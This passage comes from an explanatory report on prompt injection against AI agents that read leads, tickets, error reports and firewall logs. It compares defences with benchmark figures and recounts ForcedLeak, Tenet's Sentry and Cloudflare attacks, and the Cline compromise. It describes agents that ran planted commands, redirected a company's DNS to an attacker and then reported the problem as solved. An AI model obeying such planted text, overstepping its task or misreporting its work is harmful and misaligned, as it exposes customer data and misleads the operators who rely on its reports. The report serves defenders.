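Software can also check the agent's output. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine set-ups with more than 20,000 adaptive attacks that tried to extract secrets. Every defence that relied on the model eventually failed. When ordinary program code checked each reply before the user received it, nothing leaked in 15,000 attacks. However, a program can search for a known secret much more easily than it can determine whether a customer's name belongs in a particular email.

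Allowlists of web addresses avoid that difficulty because they restrict the destination instead of the content. Salesforce's Trusted URLs works this way, although Zenity later found addresses that the check failed to recognise. Allowlists also need maintenance. According to *What Gets Measured Gets Managed* (2025), an expired domain can go unnoticed for months, and attackers look for such domains to register.

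That paper proposes blocking any domain registered after a chosen date, even if it is on a Content Security Policy's allowlist. For an agent's allowlist, a company could record each domain's registration date when adding it and block the domain if its registration date later changes to a newer one. This would have caught the $5 domain in ForcedLeak, since Noma's purchase created a new registration. It would not help with shared hosts such as Amazon's, or if an attacker took over a trusted supplier's website.

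### How much usefulness separation costs

Supporters of strict separation argue that it doesn't depend on recognising an attack. Even if clever wording fools a filter or the model reading the message, that model can't use a tool it doesn't have. Critics usually reply that people buy agents to handle messages nobody planned for, which an agent with a fixed plan can't do.

Ma and colleagues compared both kinds of defence on the same tasks, using an agent running GPT-4o-mini:

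| Defence | Attack success, fixed text | Attack success, rewritten text | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.6% | 52.4% | 66.7% |
| Spotlighting | 51.7% | 46.8% | 59.6% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 0.0% | 28.0% | 43.9% |
| ProtectAI (filter) | 7.2% | 15.4% | 47.4% |
| Progent (rules for each call) | 8.2% | 7.7% | 63.2% |
| ROPE (rules on where inputs come from) | 6.4% | 4.4% | 59.6% |
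| CaMeL (fixed plan and tags) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 26.3% |

The last column covers only 57 tasks, so a gap of a few points may be due to chance. CaMeL's loss is much too large to be explained that way. The loss was smaller in a result that Narisetty and colleagues quote from CaMeL's developers, where an agent using OpenAI's o3 completed 77% of tasks with CaMeL and 84% without it. A stronger planning model probably writes better programs. With GPT-5.4-mini, Ma and colleagues measured a fall from 77% to 53%.

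The type of task matters at least as much. Li and colleagues count only 6 of the 97 tasks in the older AgentDojo benchmark as requiring the agent to change its plan after reading something. All of their own tasks require this, and CaMeL completed none of them. A fixed plan works well for summarising a lead or logging a call, but usually not for resolving a ticket.

CaMeL is also slow. *AttriGuard* (2026) measured delays 10 to 100 times those of an undefended agent. A rep waiting for an answer would notice the delay, but it might not matter for tickets that an agent sorts overnight.

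ROPE lets the agent change its plan, but allows a sensitive input, such as a payment recipient, only if the value traces back to the user. On the open-ended tasks by Li and colleagues, it reduced the success of rewritten attacks on GPT-4o-mini from 59% to 3%, while utility fell only from 47% to 43%. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, utility fell more, from 37% to 25%. Ma and several of the same colleagues also developed ROPE, so an independent test would be welcome. ROPE's rule is hard to apply to sales work, because the address for a reply to a lead normally comes from the lead rather than the user.

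These restrictions are more valuable when the user's request is vague. Ma and colleagues compared tasks in which the user named the action with tasks that left it to outside text, such as "do everything on this to-do list". Against GPT-4o-mini protected by PIGuard, rewritten attacks succeeded in 17% of cases when the user had specified everything and 54% when the user had left the action open. Only 24 cases left the action open, but undefended agents showed the same pattern. Progent and ROPE kept attack success at or below 11% for both kinds of task on the main models tested. A request like "Answer this lead's questions", the kind Noma used in ForcedLeak, lets the lead decide much of what the agent does.

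With a resistant model, a company may gain little from strict separation. Claude Haiku 4.5 followed only 1.8% of rewritten attacks without a defence. CaMeL reduced this to 0.5%, but utility fell from 70% to 40%, a loss few sales managers would accept. The case for separation is better against the stronger attackers that Kurakin and colleagues used, which eventually succeeded in a third of scenarios even against Gemini 4 Argon.

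A company could also use a restricted reader for new leads and tickets from strangers, where a summary is often enough, and a more capable agent for records that only employees can write. The more capable agent would stay protected only if nobody copied strangers' text into those records.

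## What has been observed in deployed systems

Experiments can't show how many companies have connected an agent to an open form, or whether attackers are trying to exploit one. That evidence comes mostly from security firms' searches and field tests, and from one real attack on a software project.

### Counting exposed companies

Cato's researchers used an ordinary Google search to find Jira service portals, and Zenity reported more than 3,000 Copilot Studio agents that revealed their tools. Each finding covers only part of what an attack needs, because a portal may have no agent behind it, and an agent that reveals its tools may have no access to anything worth stealing.

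Searches from outside also miss vulnerable companies. A lead form looks the same whether Agentforce or a person reads the leads, so nobody could have identified the companies exposed to ForcedLeak by looking at their websites. The counts could therefore be higher or lower than the number of companies an attacker could steal from.

Market share is an even poorer guide to how many companies are vulnerable. Coker (2026), in *"Ghostjacking" Exploits AI Agents' Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls*, reports a claim by the security company Tenet that half of the Fortune 500 are vulnerable to one of its attacks. The supporting figures are the shares of those companies that use Cloudflare, a provider of firewalls and other network services (42%), and the monitoring service Datadog (48%). But a company can use either service without letting an agent read its logs, let alone change its settings.

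### Spam through open helpdesks

People abuse open helpdesk queues on a large scale for purposes unrelated to AI. When a company that uses Zendesk accepts anonymous tickets, it asks for an email address and sends a confirmation there. If a spammer enters somebody else's address, that person receives an email from a real company with a subject line the spammer wrote. In October 2025, the journalist behind Krebs on Security (2025) received dozens of these emails in a week from The Washington Post's helpdesk alone.

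A larger wave began on 18 January 2026, according to ITdaily's *Hackers abuse Zendesk ticket system to send spam emails*. The emails came from the helpdesks of Discord, Riot Games, Dropbox and many others, and some people said they received more than 1,000. Malwarebytes found no reports of malicious links or phishing in the emails and could not identify a motive (*Spammers abuse Zendesk to flood inboxes with legitimate-looking emails, but why?*, 2026).

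Zendesk traced the emails to customers that let anyone submit a request. It introduced features to detect the spam, but TechRadar's *A fresh wave of Zendesk spam emails is hitting users* reports that the spam returned. On 10 March Zendesk also added email verification for anonymous requests sent through its API, and these requests now start as suspended tickets. The change suggests that some spammers had sent requests straight to the API, where a CAPTCHA on the web form wouldn't have slowed them.

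Somebody had therefore found many companies with open queues and automated ticket filing. An attacker who needed a few hundred submissions to get past a resistant agent could evidently make them. Any company with an agent triaging every new ticket would also have fed it the spammers' text.

But the spammers only needed the confirmation email, so it didn't matter to them what happened to the ticket. Someone planting instructions needs the ticket to survive until an AI agent reads it, and a flood of junk would probably lead staff to delete tickets in bulk. The campaign is good evidence that attackers can reach these queues, but it doesn't show that they are interested in the AI agents that read them.

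In 2017 the security researcher Inti De Ceukelaire described an older technique, the "Ticket Trick", that used a company's helpdesk to get into its workplace services. Services such as Slack admitted anyone with an email address at the company's domain. De Ceukelaire signed up with the company's support address, so the confirmation email became a support ticket. He could read the ticket because he had registered on the support portal under the address that sends those confirmations, and the portal hadn't verified it. This let him join as if he were an employee, even though the helpdesk and the workplace service both worked as their makers intended.

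### Fake error reports at real companies

In June 2026, Tenet tested planted instructions on agents that real developers were using. It sent the instructions through Sentry, a service that collects error reports from websites and apps. A website that uses Sentry has a public address, called a DSN, in its code, and visitors' browsers send error reports to that address. Anyone can copy the address and send an invented error, much as anyone can submit a message through a contact form.

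In *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026), Tenet Security describes planting an error report in Sentry that contained a command to run, formatted like Sentry's own advice on fixing a problem. When a developer asked a coding agent to fix the unresolved errors, the agent fetched the report through Sentry's MCP server and ran the command with the developer's access. Tenet counted 2,388 organisations with addresses open to this attack and more than 100 agents that acted on the planted errors.

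The command installed a package that Tenet controlled. According to HEAL Security's *New Agentjacking Attack Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent to Run Code*, the package checked for sensitive settings and measured the sizes of certain configuration files, then sent Tenet's server a limited report labelled as a security scan. The reports came from machines belonging to a Fortune 500 cloud company, a large hosting provider, start-ups and individual developers, although Tenet calls this controlled testing.

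In this case, employees made ordinary requests of their own accord, and their agents found a stranger's text and acted on it. This is stronger evidence than a demonstration on a researcher's own account, because in laboratory tests researchers assume that an agent reads the planted record.

#### What the 85% measures

News reports also give a success rate of 85% but differ on the denominator. The Hacker News (2026) describes tests against over 100 organisations with an 85% success rate "against injected errors". Muncaster (2026), in *New "Agentjacking" Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents*, says Tenet confirmed that the attack worked against over 100 real targets and had an 85% success rate across the most popular agents. Tenet's own summary counts 100 agents, some of which could belong to the same organisation.

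The 85% figure is unlikely to be a rate among real companies. Tenet's package sent a report only when an agent ran it, so Tenet couldn't distinguish an agent that read the planted error and ignored it from one that never saw it. If 85% were the share of targeted organisations where the attack worked, Tenet would have targeted only about 120, and nearly all of them would have had an agent connected to Sentry and a developer who asked it about errors. The figure more probably comes from agents that the researchers were running themselves.

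The more useful number is the count of more than 100 agents. If each belonged to a different organisation, the attack worked at no fewer than 4% of the 2,388 organisations. The share where it would work could be considerably higher, because Tenet may not have tried them all and some developers may not have asked their agents about errors during the test.

Neither number applies directly to leads and tickets. The developers had asked for a fix and the planted text claimed to be one, so the agents had a good reason to follow it. Coding agents can also run commands, which lets an attacker do almost anything, while a sales agent has a fixed set of tools. But Muncaster reports that the coding agents ran the planted command even when they were instructed to ignore untrusted data, so a CRM administrator has little reason to trust a similar instruction.

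#### Sentry's answer and the August follow-up

Tenet told Sentry about the attack on 3 June, six days before publishing. Sentry acknowledged the problem but called it "technically not defensible" and left the fix mainly to the model makers. It did add a filter for one piece of text, but an attacker could presumably avoid the filter by rewording.

Tenet, which sells security for AI agents, says its attack gets past firewalls and other existing defences because every step is authorised. Its later advice, reported by Coker, contradicts this. Tenet recommends blocking agents' outbound network access by default and says this alone stops both the attacker's download and the leak. Many companies already own software that can block this access.

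The advice accompanied a second set of attacks, presented at the DEF CON security conference on 9 August. One used Cloudflare's firewall, which copies each malicious request it blocks word for word into a log. When an analyst asked an agent to review the blocked requests, the agent mistook the attacker's text for a genuine finding. It changed the company's DNS records so that web traffic and email would go to the attacker, and reported the problem as solved. The attack worked nine times out of ten against Claude Code. If that means ten attempts, the true success rate could be from about 55% to almost 100%.

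Tenet also found more than 2,700 public Datadog keys that would let an outsider plant a false alert. A company that listed its forms and support addresses would miss all of these entry points, because people rarely think of a firewall log or an error report as a message from a stranger.

### The Cline compromise

Tenet's tests were research. The nearest thing to a real attack through a support ticket happened to Cline, an open-source AI coding tool with about five million installs. Its developers work on GitHub, a code-sharing site where anyone with an account can report a bug by opening an "issue", which works much like a support ticket. On 21 December 2025 they added an agent, running Claude Opus 4.5, to read each new issue and respond. The issue's title went straight into the agent's prompt, and the agent could run commands.

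In *Clinejection*, security researcher Adnan Khan describes what an outsider could do with this. He made a copy of the project and opened an issue with a title that resembled an error message. The title included an instruction for the agent to install a helper program before continuing its work. The agent installed it in every attempt (Khan doesn't say how many he made), and the installation ran his code.

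The maintainers had limited the agent's permissions on GitHub, and the only secret it could access directly was the key to its Anthropic account. A separate nightly job used the more valuable credentials for publishing new versions of Cline. Both jobs shared a cache, which stores files so that automated jobs don't have to download them repeatedly. Code started by the triage agent could fill the cache with junk until GitHub deleted the old files, then replace them with altered ones. The nightly job would load the altered files and run the attacker's code with access to the publishing credentials. Khan tested only the first step of this attack. As in AppOmni's ServiceNow test, an agent with few permissions could reach something more powerful through a connection that its owners hadn't thought of as a permission.

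Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026 and tried several more times to reach Cline but got no substantive reply. He published on 9 February, and Cline removed the triage agent the same day. It also tried to replace its publishing credentials but deleted the wrong one. On 17 February someone used the surviving credential to publish an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line tool.

The compromised version of Cline, v2.3.0, installed the personal assistant agent OpenClaw on the user's computer. This version stayed available for roughly eight hours, according to SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised*. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) quotes an estimate of about 4,000 downloads. The number of affected machines was probably lower than the headline suggests, since automated systems download packages too. OpenClaw itself is not malicious, and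 Cline found no evidence that users' data had been exposed, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680*.

#### Whether prompt injection was the way in

Nobody disputes that the release was unauthorised, but the evidence that it began with a planted issue is circumstantial. Khan had been watching Cline's public logs and saw the nightly job fail between 31 January and 3 February, in a way characteristic of a cache-poisoning tool he had released. He considers the triage agent "the most obvious path" but says it is unclear whether the intruder used it. On 10 February someone emailed him anonymously, saying they had obtained working Cline credentials.

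*Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* argues that the intruder came across Khan's public test before he announced it and copied the method. This fits the dates of the failures. Snyk's *How "Clinejection" Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) instead says someone exploited the flaw eight days after Khan's disclosure. The prompt injection itself can't have happened that late, because Cline had removed the agent by then. If the attacker got in through a planted issue, they must have stolen the credential by 9 February and waited to use it.

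Prompt injection is the best available explanation. A record of the titles the agent read and the commands it ran could confirm it. Cline told Khan in February that it was still reviewing past activity.

A company's private CRM is harder to attack than Cline was, because Cline's configuration was public. Anyone could read the agent's prompt, see its list of tools and practise on an exact copy, as Khan did. The damage also depended on the agent being able to run any command, which an agent doesn't need for sorting tickets. Khan recommended removing that ability.

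### Planted instructions on the public web

In April 2026 Google published the results of a search for planted instructions in Common Crawl, an archive that saves two to three billion web pages a month. Google's researchers first looked for typical phrases, such as those telling an AI to ignore its instructions. They then used the Gemini model to classify whether the text was out of place on the page, and people checked the results. Without these later steps, most of the matches would have been articles about prompt injection.

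Most of the planted text that remained was fairly harmless. Some website owners were playing pranks, some wanted AI assistants to recommend their business, and others wanted to keep AI systems away. A few pages contained instructions to steal data or delete a visitor's files, but these were crude and mostly looked like experiments. Google saw little sign of the data theft methods that researchers had published in 2025.

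Malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gives no count for either month, so the starting number could be very small. It expects attacks to become more frequent and sophisticated as agents become more valuable targets and attackers automate their work.

The search provides little evidence about forms and tickets. Common Crawl doesn't include pages behind a login, so it excludes every private CRM and helpdesk queue. An attacker who wants one manufacturer's customer list would also submit the text through that manufacturer's form instead of publishing it. A search for typical phrases would probably have missed the text in ForcedLeak, which was mostly a list of questions.

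### How a theft could go unnoticed

The vendors' public statements don't establish whether criminals have stolen data through a lead form or support ticket. Microsoft listed no known exploitation of ShareLeak, for example, and Salesforce did not say in its statement on ForcedLeak whether it had looked for earlier victims.

Even a careful investigation might find nothing, because these attacks leave ordinary-looking traces. An employee's agent searches the CRM under the employee's name, so the log shows a sales rep looking up leads. Data sent by email comes from a legitimate account. Data sent in an image URL appears as one web request among the thousands that the rep's browser makes in a day. Data sent through a DNS lookup may leave no record unless the company logs those lookups.

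Atlassian's audit log would list the agent's tool calls, but an investigator would still have to work out that a ticket had prompted them. The best evidence of this is the planted ticket, which staff may have deleted as spam months earlier.

The victim may also never learn that its data was copied. The intruder at Cline published a package that anyone could download and compare with the source code, but a copied customer list goes unnoticed until somebody uses it. Even then, a customer who gets a phishing email cannot tell which company lost the address.

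For a rough calculation with invented numbers, suppose that a company notices such a theft 10% of the time, and that one in five of those that notice identifies the cause and makes it public. Each theft then has a 2% chance of becoming a known case. With 50 thefts, there would be a 36% chance of no public case (0.98^50). With 500, that chance would be well under 0.1%. Poor logging could therefore easily hide a few dozen thefts, but it would be an unconvincing explanation for the lack of public cases if there had been many hundreds.

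Criminals may also have had little need for this method because easier ones were available. The large thefts from Salesforce customers in 2025 had no reported link to ForcedLeak. Planting text in a form and waiting for someone to ask an agent the right question is slower and less certain than those easier methods. Criminals would have more reason to use it if companies blocked the easier methods, or if agents that start automatically became common enough to shorten the wait.

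A company that wants to know whether its own agent has been attacked can store the text the agent read alongside each tool call, so that an investigator can trace a strange search back to the ticket that caused it. The log would contain customers' messages, so it would need protection too. A simpler measure is to add a decoy lead with an email address that the company uses nowhere else. If mail arrives there, somebody has probably taken the list of leads, although the company can't tell from the mail whether an agent handed it over.
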